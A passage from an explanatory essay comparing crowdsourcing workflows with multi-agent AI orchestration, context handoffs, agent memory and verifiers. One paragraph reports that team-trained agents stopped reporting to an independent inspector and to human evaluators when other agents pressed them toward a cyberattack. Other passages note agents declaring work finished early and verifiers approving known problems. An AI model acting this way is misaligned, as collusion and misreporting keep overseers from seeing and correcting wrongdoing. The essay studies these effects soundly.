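The first two terms deal with versions of Turkomatic's two planning errors. The first term rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, because without that reward it tended to do everything itself, which the report calls "serial collapse". But a model can earn this reward by starting many subagents with nothing useful to do, which the report calls "spurious parallelism", so the second term rewards only finished subtasks. During training, the developers gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that eventually only the final result counted.

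They also limited the orchestrator's time, counting only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, and these need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the total is 41 rather than 63. Of the three subtasks, only the 40-step one might reduce the total if divided further. Turkomatic's workers had no comparable reason to divide tasks where it would help.

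Zarov and colleagues took the opposite approach to blame with Avalon-M1-Mini, the model behind the organisations of one lead and up to eight other instances. The instances all run on the same weights, and training gave them all the same reward for the team's result. The lead starts by writing a plan and deciding whom to hire. A deadline made parallel work worthwhile, and a penalty for hiring fewer instances than the budget allowed kept the lead from doing the job alone.

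| System | What learned to organise | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsyncThink | One small model, as orchestrator and subagents | The same base model, trained to think in one sequence, or sampled twice with a vote | 89.0% of number puzzles fully solved, against 68.6% and 70.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 Agent Swarm | The orchestrator only | K2.5 working alone | 78.4% on BrowseComp, against 60.6% |
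| Avalon-M1-Mini | All instances, on shared weights | The same model working alone | Better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 points on average over all 16 |

These gains are less impressive when the comparison is fairer to the single agent. K2.5 working alone scored 74.9 percent on BrowseComp when it could discard its accumulated history as its context filled up, only 3.5 points behind the swarm. The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, which requires filling in large tables from the web, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent. AsyncThink's orchestrator got a new allowance of 2,000 tokens each time it collected an answer, so part of its gain on the puzzles may have come from writing more. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, AsyncThink only matched the best voting baseline, at 38.7 percent, although its longest chain of dependent tokens was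 28 percent shorter.

These results are also limited as a test of planning, because comparing a team with a single agent shows what the team adds but not what training the planner adds. Avalon offers some evidence on training. Zarov and colleagues put two other models, which had not trained as organisations, into the same setup. Both did worse with eight hires than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, by averages of 2.7 and 5.2 points. Practice evidently helps, though the other models may have struggled more with unfamiliar tools than with planning. In AsyncThink, removing the reward for parallel work lowered the puzzle score from 89.0 to 85.3 percent and made the longest chain of tokens 38 percent longer, so the reward improved the score as well as speed.

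At the start of training, 71 percent of Avalon's opening plans for building software from scratch split the program into components and gave each to a different instance. By the end, only 36 percent did. Plans in which one instance owned the code while others tested and reviewed it rose from 22 to 49 percent. The same shift away from components appeared on benchmarks outside the training set. Turkomatic was built on the assumption that a big job should be divided repeatedly, but Avalon, which was trained on the results of its plans, often kept the central piece whole. On most coding tests, though, even Avalon's teams did no better than one agent.

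### What a strong planner still doesn't know

A better orchestrator makes a large difference when everything else stays the same. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer directly, and all ten models chose their subagents from the same pool. GPT-5.4 averaged 50.5, and the weakest model, Qwen3-30b-a3b, averaged 25.2. On a task that required finding and downloading about eleven files, these two models scored 87.8 and 21.7. If Turkomatic's crowd divided jobs badly, a strong model could plausibly have fixed much of that problem.

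But Kimi K2.5's skill at dividing work didn't carry over as well as Kimi's own results might suggest. It came ninth of the ten models, with an average of 32.8, even though *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no other industrial system whose makers had explicitly disclosed training the orchestrator in this way. K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model in the test, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. K2.5 came second, though, on two tasks that depended on assigning the right work to the right subagent. It may have learned behavior that suits Kimi's own system better than the one Gao and colleagues built.

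The weakest stage was also different. A model that graded the runs gave lower marks for merging the subagents' results than for dividing the work or handing it out, and the weaker orchestrators had the most trouble with merging. Turkomatic's requesters could fix a bad merge as well as a bad division, so better planning alone wouldn't have made their intervention unnecessary. Gao and colleagues also found that orchestrators did better when given notes drawn from earlier runs, which Turkomatic's workers didn't have.

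None of this tests the other half of what the requester contributed. The models in these experiments worked on tasks with an answer key, a scoring program or a written standard, and reinforcement learning needs one of these to base the reward on. In real requests, the requester's standard is often unstated. A model can guess common preferences better than a hurried crowd worker, and can fill in a reasonable budget for the weekend in Seattle, but it can't work out from the request alone that the family hates museums. So Turkomatic's finding probably still holds for jobs like planning that trip, and much less for jobs where the request includes everything that matters.

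For these jobs, a model can ask the requester before dividing the work, which doesn't require better planning. Chi and colleagues suggest going further in future systems, with people and models designing the plan together before it runs and an orchestrator that can send questions to a person. This would focus the requester's effort on the stage when the plan is easiest to change. Later edits are less of a burden than they were in 2012, because rerunning a subagent doesn't mean waiting for another stranger to take the task. But they still invalidate everything built on the old version, and a swarm of 100 agents can build a lot in the time a person takes to read the plan.

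To intervene, a requester also has to find out that something is wrong, and training a team to succeed together may make that harder. In one of Zarov and colleagues' simulated scenarios, the agents could take control away from a human committee, but never did. Early in training, agents in every run reported a concern to an independent inspector, but from the middle of training onwards, they did so in at most 7 percent of runs. In another scenario, where other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack, reports to the human evaluators fell from 77 percent of runs to none. In a third, about a falsified safety report, reporting dropped and then largely recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the declines happened because training never rewarded the agents for telling anyone outside the team, but they didn't test this. These reports were about serious wrongdoing rather than unclear requests,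 but a requester who waits for the team to raise a problem also relies on the agents to tell someone outside the team.

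## What each worker is told about the rest of the job

CrowdForge's workers couldn't see each other's work, so they could repeat or contradict one another. Showing every worker everything would help prevent this, but each would have more to read and may copy an earlier mistake instead of noticing it. Whoever writes a task page or a subagent's prompt has to choose how much to include about the rest of the job.

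In *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks*, Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh tried showing people very little of the rest of the report. In 2016 they had 19 office workers, in six groups of colleagues, write reports with a tool called MicroWriter. Group members typed in ideas and labelled them. Each then turned a few related ideas into a paragraph, without having to consider the rest of the report. Once someone had used an idea in a paragraph, the software removed it from the pool, so nobody had to read the other paragraphs to avoid repeating them.

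The groups quickly came up with a wide variety of ideas, but people had to do some reordering and smoothing of the paragraphs outside the tool to make the report consistent. They also still needed to coordinate when they discussed ideas. The group members were colleagues who knew the project and sat in the same room, so strangers would presumably have needed even more help.

### Starting from someone else's answer

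*Programming with Human Computation* (Little, 2011) compared an iterative workflow, in which each worker saw and built on earlier workers' answers, with a parallel workflow, in which everyone started from scratch without seeing earlier answers. Little ran the experiments at MIT using TurKit, a toolkit that made it easy for a program to hire people on Mechanical Turk.

In the main experiment, each workflow produced six descriptions of each of 30 images, and voters compared each new description with the best one so far. On a ten-point scale, the iterative descriptions averaged 7.9 after six rounds and the parallel ones 7.4 (p = .04). The gap seemed to widen over the rounds. Longer descriptions tended to get higher ratings, so some of the gain may have come from workers adding sentences to already decent text.

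Little also asked workers to invent names for fictional companies, five at a time. Workers in the iterative workflow saw the names suggested so far. The names they came up with had a higher average rating but less variety, and Little estimated that the parallel workflow was more likely to produce a name rated above about 8. A company only needs one name, so the parallel workflow may be the better choice despite its lower average.

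In the third experiment, workers typed guesses under the words of a blurred text. On one passage, workers who saw earlier guesses were reluctant to change them, and the group got stuck on a bad reading. Workers guessing separately did very well on the same passage. Over all the passages, though, Little found no significant difference in accuracy between the two methods. When people guess separately, something still has to pick the right guess. One worker correctly read a word as "entertaining", but the program that merged the guesses chose at random among that, "advertising" and "Aeroplane", and picked "Aeroplane".

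Workers can make an early error easier to correct by marking what they aren't sure of. In another of Little's examples, a series of workers deciphered a nearly illegible handwritten comment on an essay, while others voted on their guesses. The workers put brackets around doubtful words so the next person knew where to look. They got about 90 percent of the words right, but misread the grade "B-" as a signature.

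A model revising earlier work also has to choose between improving it and starting again. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, from March 2026, describes a model that revised web pages over 5 to 15 rounds while another instance criticized them. The pages generally improved, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle to the last one. The model's instructions required it to decide after each round whether to refine its design or switch to a completely different style. For a fictional museum, it spent nine rounds on a dark landing page, then scrapped it and built a 3D gallery with doorways between the rooms. Little's workers had no such instruction, and someone earning a few cents to improve a description doesn't have much reason to throw it away.

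### A plan that everyone can see

Improving one description is simpler than making many decisions fit together. In a day's itinerary, a longer museum visit leaves less time for lunch, and a different restaurant changes the route to the next stop. *Human Computation Tasks with Global Constraints* (Zhang, Law and colleagues, 2012) introduced Mobi, a trip-planning system that showed every worker the whole plan.

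The requester described the trip in ordinary language and could add numerical limits, such as at least two hours of "cool artsy things". Whoever suggested an activity also chose its category, so the software only had to add up the hours in each category. Each worker saw the current itinerary, a map, and everyone's ideas, and could edit any part of the plan. When the plan broke a limit, the software told workers in a to-do item at the top of the ideas. In one case, the itinerary needed exactly one lunch and had none.

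To test these items, the researchers wrote a day-trip request for each of eight American cities and posted it with and without the to-do list. Workers earned 15 cents for making any edit, however small. With the list, the crowd met all the numerical limits in every city, significantly faster than without it. Some itineraries made without the list still broke a limit when the experiment ended. In the four cities for which the researchers give costs, 15 to 21 people produced a plan for $4.65 to $9.60. The New York itinerary went through 193 edits, and its 11 activities came from only 6 of the 17 workers.

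Both versions showed workers the whole plan, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing all of it is better than seeing part. It did show that workers made faster progress when the software also listed what was still wrong. Turkomatic displayed its growing tree of tasks to the requester, who had to read it to find the problems. Mobi could find some problems automatically by counting, but it couldn't check a request like "nothing too tiring for my mother", which workers had to keep in mind themselves.

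The plan for a day trip also fits on one screen, so a worker who joins partway through can understand it quickly. A partly solved mathematics problem is much harder to pick up.

### Ten minutes with a stranger's code

Buck Shlegeris (2017) proposed a game called relay programming, in which a team works on a hard problem but nobody may spend more than ten minutes on it. Ought, a research organisation, supported a trial of the game from September to November 2018. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes the trial as part of research into "factored cognition", the idea that people can solve complex problems by dividing them into parts that make sense on their own.

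The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require both mathematics and programming. The first player made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem started. Goldhaber and Evans thought one of the players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The comparison is rough because some problems got much more time than others and the players had little practice. Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, but that better strategies might change this.

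The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a single wrong line of code that was still there when the last player finished. The code was long and complicated, and ten minutes wasn't enough to find the fault.

One player later described sometimes taking over a problem and finding ten pages of notes on everything people had tried, with no clear next step. Reading them took the whole turn. The player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job that didn't require understanding the rest, such as writing a fast test of whether a number is prime for a problem about prime numbers.

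Players gradually made the notes more useful by using brackets and crossed-out text to show which parts to read and which to ignore. Some spent their turns tidying the document and writing a list of next steps. A reader of the write-up suggested making this a formal role, so that every few turns one player would only organise the notes. The organisers didn't test this, but it would have taken some coding time and saved later players reading time.

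### Notes for the next shift

A model instance can read ten pages in seconds, so it won't spend its whole turn catching up, but it can still inherit work in a confusing state. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared long programming projects to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. The company had asked Claude to build whole web applications, which took more work than would fit in one context.

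Instances tended to try to build everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, so the next one had to guess what its predecessor had been doing. Later in the project, a new instance would see that much of the application existed and declare the job finished too early.

Anthropic's solution was to give the first instance a different job from the others. This "initializer" wrote a script to start the application, a file for progress notes, and a detailed list of features. For a copy of Anthropic's own chat site, it listed more than 200 features, each with steps for checking it, and marked them all as failing. Every later instance made a small amount of progress, left the code in working order, and updated the notes. The next instance could read the notes and the project's history in Git, a system that records changes to code.

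Like Mobi's to-do items, the feature list shows a newcomer what is still missing, which is hard to see from a half-built application. But Mobi's software recalculated its items after every edit, while the agents' list is an ordinary file that an instance can damage. AI Engineer (2026), a page about a conference talk, explains that Anthropic's team chose the JSON data format for the list because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text, though they could still do so.

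This way of working is now common. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that you can build a basic version in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that Google and Anthropic have both turned the pattern into products.

An agent with a full context can hand over to a fresh instance or use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary so that the same run can continue. Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which began wrapping up early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Engineers called this "context anxiety". Starting again with an empty context and a good handoff file solved the problem.

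Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't behave this way. By March 2026, Anthropic had dropped the resets and was running the builder as one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old resets "dead weight". Claude Opus 4.6 also didn't need the work divided into one-feature sprints. The handoffs had compensated for a weakness in one model, and once that weakness was gone, they only added cost and delay.

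### When a fresh start is worth it

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) offers a way to calculate whether a handoff is worthwhile. Its deliberately simple model treats a job as a chain of steps that must all succeed, with each step adding text to the context. The model then has two penalties, one that favors a handoff and one that counts against it.

The attention tax is the extra risk of failure that a long-running agent faces at a step because its context is so full. The comparison is with a fresh agent that has only the task and a summary. The handoff tax is the extra risk that comes from having a summary instead of the full record, after allowing for the benefit of a shorter context. Splitting beats one long run when:

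*total attention tax avoided > handoff tax × number of handoffs*

Anchan and Sen measure both taxes as "log-loss", the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success. For small risks, this is almost the same as the chance of failure, so a 1 percent risk is a loss of about 0.01. Log-loss is convenient because you can add the losses of all the steps instead of multiplying their probabilities.

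If the loss rises in a straight line as the context grows, the condition becomes quite simple. For a new agent at every step, splitting wins when:

*L > 2(h + λs) / λk*

Here *L* is the number of steps, *h* is the handoff tax, *s* is the length of the summary in tokens, *k* is the number of tokens each step adds, and *λ* is the extra loss per token of context.

In Anchan and Sen's example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. Each transaction adds 400 tokens, a summary takes 300, the handoff tax is 0.02, and each token of context adds 0.000005 to the loss. So *λs* is 0.0015, *λk* is 0.002, and the right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5. One agent should therefore handle a ledger of up to 21 transactions alone, while a new agent for every transaction does better on a ledger of 22 or more.

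It's better still to give each agent several transactions, since this means fewer handoffs. For a long job, the best number is roughly √(2*h*/*λk*), which is about 4.5 here. With a starting task of 1,000 tokens and a basic loss of 0.002 per step, the model gives these chances of completing the ledger without a failed step:

| Arrangement | 20 transactions | 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|
| One agent throughout | 57% | 0.002% |
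| New agent every five transactions | 71% | 16% |
| New agent every transaction | 56% | 5% |

Anchan and Sen chose plausible values for these inputs rather than measuring them, but the example helps explain a dispute about agent teams. Some researchers have proved that a single agent should always do at least as well as a team with the same information, assuming the agent uses a long context as effectively as a short one. Under that assumption, *λ* is zero, there is no attention tax to avoid, and every handoff is a loss. A falling *λ* would explain why splitting work helps less with newer models, and it fits Anthropic's experience with resets.

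Anchan and Sen also ran a real version of the ledger task with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. Some transactions released or reversed earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a note. One system used a single growing conversation. The other started a new agent every five transactions and gave it a note with the balance, the open holds, and the last twelve transactions.

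As its context grew, the single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 percent to 71 percent. From separate measurements of this decline and of the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen predicted that splitting would start to win at ten transactions. They tested 100 ledgers at each of three lengths:

| Length of ledger | Correct final balance, one agent | Correct final balance, new agent every five |
|---|---|---|
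| 20 transactions | 49% | 64% |
| 50 transactions | 4% | 18% |
| 100 transactions | 0% | 10% |

The split system won at every length, as predicted. On the longest ledgers, it also read about 0.2 million tokens, compared with 2 million for the single agent, which reread its whole conversation at every step. But all three lengths were well past the predicted crossover, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent wins below ten. The estimate of the handoff tax was also too uncertain to rule out zero.

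The task also made handoffs unusually easy. A transaction could refer back at most twelve places, and the note listed the last twelve transactions, so the designers knew in advance what a successor would need. The relay players did not. On open-ended work, handoffs could hurt performance much more, and nobody could measure the loss until the job was under way.

Even these well-designed notes passed on mistakes. Some transactions were fees, calculated as a percentage of the current balance. In the split system, agents got 7 percent of the fees wrong among the first ten transactions, and 72 percent after the fiftieth. The error rate rose because the balance they inherited was usually wrong by then, not because their arithmetic got worse. When that balance was right, they got nearly all the later fees right. Each agent started with a fresh context, so it could see the last few transactions clearly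 but couldn't check the starting balance.

In a separate test, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text between the instructions and a word problem. With about 63,000 tokens of this text, the model got the arithmetic wrong 6 percent of the time, hardly more than with none. But it left out the answer line that the instructions asked for in 25.5 percent of its replies, which it had never done without the extra text. Most of those replies still had the right number. This suggests repeating an instruction close to where the agent needs it, which takes much less computation than starting a new agent.

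### How much agents remember in late 2026

A single run can now last for hours, but a new session still starts with a fresh context. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that, in Claude Code, Claude can then read instructions people have written and its own notes from earlier sessions. Programmers can share the project's instructions with their team by storing them with the code.

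Most products that developers call memory are collections of files. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory that persists between sessions, in which Claude can create, read, change and delete text. The developer's application stores the files, and Anthropic says any later conversation given the same files can continue from them.

An instance's own memory is its context during a run, including the approaches that failed and its reasons for a decision. Compaction keeps some of this. Files are notes rather than memory, whatever the product calls them, if another instance of the same model could use them to continue the work as well as a new session of the "same" agent could. A successor gets only what an earlier instance or a person wrote down, unless the developer copies the whole conversation with a fork. Crowd workers had no equivalent of a fork, because nobody could copy one worker's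 memory into the next.

Crowd workers did have notes. In Little's iterative workflow, the note was the previous answer. Mobi's workers shared a plan and a list of ideas, and the relay players shared a document and their code. CrowdForge shared much less, giving each worker only the pieces needed for one task. Agent systems now combine the two approaches. The Decoder's *Claude's new dreaming feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes Anthropic's system for teams of up to 20 different agents, which each have their own context but share one set of files.

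More notes aren't necessarily better, because reading them fills up the context. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that automatically clearing old material out of the context improved performance by 29 percent in an internal test of complicated searches. Clearing it and also letting the agent keep notes improved performance by 39 percent, so most of the gain came from clearing.

Anyone who clears or summarises a context has to guess what a later step will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one way around this, which is to keep a complete log of the session outside the context. The agent can then go back and read part of the log, such as the part just before a particular action. A bad summary does less harm this way, provided the agent realises that something is missing and looks for it.

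Anthropic has also automated something like the tidying role that a reader suggested for relay programming. In May 2026 it introduced "dreaming", which Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns, and reorganises the notes. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026) reports that one purpose is to identify mistakes that agents keep making. Comparing many sessions should make a repeated mistake easier to spot than it was for any one relay player. It may help less if every session inherited the mistake from the same note, because the sessions would all agree.

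## Separating finding, fixing and checking: Soylent

When workers build on one another's work, someone has to catch mistakes before they spread. Soylent, a 2010 add-in for Microsoft Word, paid Mechanical Turk workers to edit a document while its author kept writing, and much of its design was meant to keep bad edits from reaching the author. Its Shortn feature cut wordy text, and Crowdproof corrected spelling, grammar and style. A third feature, the Human Macro, sent workers any request the author typed.

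Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Soylent* that roughly 30 percent of the results from open-ended tasks were poor, which they called the "30% rule". They based the estimate on a year of experiments and their own evaluations. Human Macro results, which no other workers checked, contained an error about 29 percent of the time. In Crowdproof, 45 percent of the distinct corrections that workers proposed were ungrammatical, so 30 percent is only a rough guide.

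### The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver

Bernstein and colleagues described two kinds of worker behind much of the bad work. One is the "Lazy Turker", who does just enough to get paid. When the researchers asked workers to proofread an error-filled paragraph from a school essay on *Of Mice and Men*, one worker just added one letter to a misspelled word, the only word that a web browser would have underlined.

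The "Eager Beaver" does too much. One worker, asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, replaced "dominant" with ten alternatives in a row, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Others left comments in the document or reformatted paragraphs, which the author would have had to clean up.

Workers also added new mistakes by accident. One changed the novel's title to *Of Mice*, and another edit described it as a film.

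Kittur (2015), in a commentary on Soylent, pointed out that adding more people would create further problems. If 100 workers could change anything in a paper, they would duplicate each other's work and contradict one another, and nobody would have the whole paper in mind.

### Three stages

Soylent's answer was a workflow called Find-Fix-Verify. In Shortn, it worked on one paragraph at a time.

In the Find stage, ten workers each marked at least one passage that could be shorter. The software kept any passage marked by at least 20 percent of them, or two workers. A Lazy Turker who could choose what to fix would always choose the easiest problem and leave the harder ones. Separating Find from Fix meant that a lazy worker had to work on a passage other people had chosen. It also made clear which edits were alternatives for the same passage, which would have been uncertain if everyone had edited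 the whole paragraph.

In the Fix stage, five workers each rewrote the passage and said whether the author could cut it altogether. They could read the whole paragraph but could edit only the part containing the passage, which limited how much an Eager Beaver could change. Having five attempts made it likely that at least one would be usable. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of being bad, all five will be bad about once in 400 times.

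In the Verify stage, five more workers saw the rewrites in random order with the changes highlighted. Each had to flag at least one rewrite with serious language problems and at least one that changed the meaning, and Soylent removed any rewrite that a majority flagged. Workers who had written a rewrite could not take part in this stage, so nobody could vote for their own. In Crowdproof, voters instead chose the best correction.

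Shortening an average paragraph with Soylent cost $1.41, of which $0.55 went on finding two passages, $0.48 on rewriting them and $0.38 (about 27 percent) on checking. The median working time across the three stages was just under two minutes, but waiting for people to accept the tasks took another 18.5 minutes.

Shortn cut five texts to between 78 and 90 percent of their original length. The remaining problems came partly from splitting the work between workers. In one sentence, two workers each made a sensible cut to a different passage, but neither could see what the other had done, and the results no longer matched.

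### How much the voters caught

Bernstein and colleagues went through all 126 of Shortn's suggested rewrites and marked which were grammatical. Their figures make it possible to work out what the Verify stage achieved:

| | Ungrammatical | Grammatical | Total | Share ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 37 | 89 | 126 | 29% |
| Removed by the voters | 19 | 15 | 34 | 56% |
| Left after checking | 18 | 74 | 92 | 20% |

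After checking, one suggestion in five was still ungrammatical. The voters made 33 mistakes, missing 18 ungrammatical rewrites and removing 15 grammatical ones. The paper reports their error rate as 26.1 percent of 137 suggestions, but 33 out of 137 is 24.1 percent. The 137 is probably a misprint, since 33 out of 126 is 26.2 percent.

Bernstein and colleagues believed that workers were better at checking suggestions than at writing them. The Shortn figures barely support this. The writers were wrong 29 percent of the time, so approving every suggestion without a vote would have been wrong just as often. The voters were wrong 26 percent of the time, even though each verdict combined the votes of several people.

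The comparison is a little unfair to the voters, who had to flag something even if every rewrite was fine. They were also looking for changes of meaning, so some of the 15 grammatical rewrites may have deserved to be removed. But neither point explains why they missed almost half of the 37 ungrammatical ones. Word's grammar checker caught 13 of the 37, including five that the voters missed.

The proofreading results are better evidence for the claim. Five texts contained 49 errors, and Crowdproof caught 33 of them and fixed 29. Since 28 of the 62 distinct corrections were ungrammatical, choosing among them at random would have gone wrong much more often than Crowdproof did. Picking one good correction from a list is probably easier than judging every item on it, as Shortn's voters had to. But the experiment doesn't show that Crowdproof needed voters. Several workers may have proposed the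 same good correction, and Bernstein and colleagues didn't test whether software could have picked the most common one instead.

### When a separate check helps a model

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a measure that also works for Soylent. They call it verifier gain:

*share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct*

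For Shortn, this gain is 80 − 71, or about 10 percentage points, if a grammatical rewrite counts as correct. A verifier can be highly accurate and still produce a small gain, for instance when nearly all the answers were already right.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers, and least when they checked their own. A verifier was more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose solutions tended to resemble its own. The strongest models in the study, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. They may have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from older families.

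Verifiers helped most with mathematics and with puzzles like Sudoku, whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. They helped less with factual questions, because a checker who doesn't know the fact can't judge the answer any better than the writer can.

Those verifiers could only read an answer and think about it. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarness*, gave theirs the source files and tools to search them, run code and redo calculations. The verifier was the same model that had done the work, but it started in fresh contexts. After ten attempts at a task, one instance investigated the points on which the attempts disagreed, and another looked for errors in what they all agreed on. A third instance read both reports, picked the best attempt and corrected it. These are average scores on five benchmarks of office work and programming:

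| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no checking | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Read ten attempts and pick one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| The same, with access to files and tools | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, picking only | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, picking and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
| VeriHarness, with both investigations in one context | 52.6 | 55.3 |

A judge that only read the attempts added very little. Access to evidence helped, and so did the system's written advice on what tends to go wrong, such as a growth rate that covers different years from those in its label. Removing that advice lowered the score by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude. Putting the two investigations in one context lowered it by only 0.8, so separating them helped but accounted for a small part of the gain. All the methods except the first also required ten attempts.

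Anthropic had a similar experience with the verifier in its system for building web applications. The agents confidently praised their own work, even when it was obviously mediocre. A separate verifier instance was lenient too, but making it sceptical was much easier than making the builder critical of its own work. In early runs, the verifier found real problems, then reasoned that they didn't matter and approved the work. An engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its prompt several times before its judgments were reasonable.

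The verifier could click through the running application as a user would. For one part of a program for making video games, it had 27 criteria to test. A single agent produced a game whose characters didn't respond to the controls, while the full system produced one that the engineer could play. But the full system cost more than 20 times as much and also had a planner and a stage-by-stage schedule, so this comparison doesn't show how much the verifier contributed.

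With the later Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer reduced the checking to one pass at the end. The verifier had become unnecessary overhead for work the model could already do reliably, but it still helped with parts at the limit of the model's ability.

### Where to spend the checking budget

Soylent spent about a quarter of its money on checking, but checking can take a much larger share of the cost when AI models do the work. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured several kinds of verifier, including models that criticise their own answers, judges that compare answers, and debates. Adding one verifier multiplied the cost by up to 53.2 and the time by up to 28.9. Spending more on checking didn't always improve accuracy, and extra checking sometimes reduced it.

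Ro and colleagues deliberately broke steps in more than 100 workflows to find out which steps most needed checking. They changed an instruction, removed some of the context or replaced an output with a faulty one, then measured the damage to the final result. Errors in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Errors in the first step did the second most harm, because a misunderstanding there could affect everything that followed. Among the middle steps, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable.

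Soylent's final check fits this pattern, and so does the damage from a bad outline in CrowdForge, where outlining was a first step. With a limited budget, Sherlock checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs. It also lets later steps start while a verifier is still working, and redoes them if the verifier makes an important change. This cut the average time to a fully checked answer by up to 48.7 percent.

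Sherlock raised accuracy by 18.3 percent on average compared with no checking. But a model with 8 billion parameters did the original work, and one of the available verifiers had 70 billion. Some of the gain may have come from using a better model as the verifier, which isn't possible when the best available model is already doing the work.

When several instances answer the same question, their votes can also help decide what to check. It seems natural to check the close votes. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, shows that this can be a mistake. The study is a calculation and doesn't involve any real models. Nine workers vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20 percent of the time. In a tenth of cases they all rely on the same misleading evidence, and most of them get the answer wrong. A verifier that is wrong only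 2 percent of the time can check about a quarter of the cases. The table gives the percentage of final answers that are wrong:

| Workers wrong when the evidence misleads | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected benefit is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57 | 7.93 | 9.06 | 7.93 |
| 90% | 11.75 | 9.98 | 9.41 | 6.73 |

When the misleading evidence fools 80 percent of the workers, close votes are the best ones to check. When it fools 90 percent, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because the workers so often agree on the wrong answer. The best policy is then to start with the unanimous votes, about 24 percent of which are wrong.

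Real agents can agree on wrong answers too. In one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, 34 percent of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. A designer can't tell which votes to check without measuring how often agreed answers are wrong, for instance by comparing a sample of unanimous answers with known correct ones.

Krishnamaneni also considers a verifier that always errs when given the same misleading evidence. In the 80 percent case, using this verifier on every answer gives an error rate of 11.80 percent, slightly higher than with no checking. The verifier is still right 98 percent of the time on ordinary cases, but the workers' majority vote is about as accurate on those.

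### Models judging their own family

Soylent could stop workers from voting for their own rewrites by barring a few accounts from the vote. Barring the AI instance that wrote an answer from checking it does much less if the verifier is an instance of the same model, since the verifier may have the same preferences and blind spots.

It's hard to measure whether models unfairly favour their own work, because a good model's answers may deserve high ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) deals with this by comparing how different models rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias, so the judges were mostly responding to something in the text.

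Other results from 2026 are less consistent. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

Results for model families vary in the same way. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found them modestly more lenient towards their own families. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human labels and found a bias towards the same model or family in most of the pairs it tested. But in *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, the effect came mainly from the Google judge and was negligible for the Anthropic and OpenAI judges.

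A judge from another company may not solve the problem if all the models favor the same kind of writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, but its title suggests that the judges may share a preference for text written by models in general. *M-GATE* compares judges with one another, so it couldn't detect a bias that all of them shared.

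*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted even when judges marked answers against a list of specific requirements. On tests of medical advice and programming, the bias was greater for longer answers, perhaps because they are harder to check.

For a verifier, though, it matters more whether favouritism lets errors through. *RubricRefine* (2026) tested this on a small scale with GPT-4.1 on tasks that required tools. GPT-4.1 succeeded 85.2 percent of the time when it checked its own work and 86.1 percent when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked it. The difference isn't meaningful, because there were only three runs with Claude.

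Lu and colleagues' results still make a verifier from another model family a sensible first choice, provided that family has a model good enough at the task. But the *VeriHarness* results favour a verifier from the same family that can open the files and redo the calculations over one from another family that can only read the answer.

### Motives and symptoms

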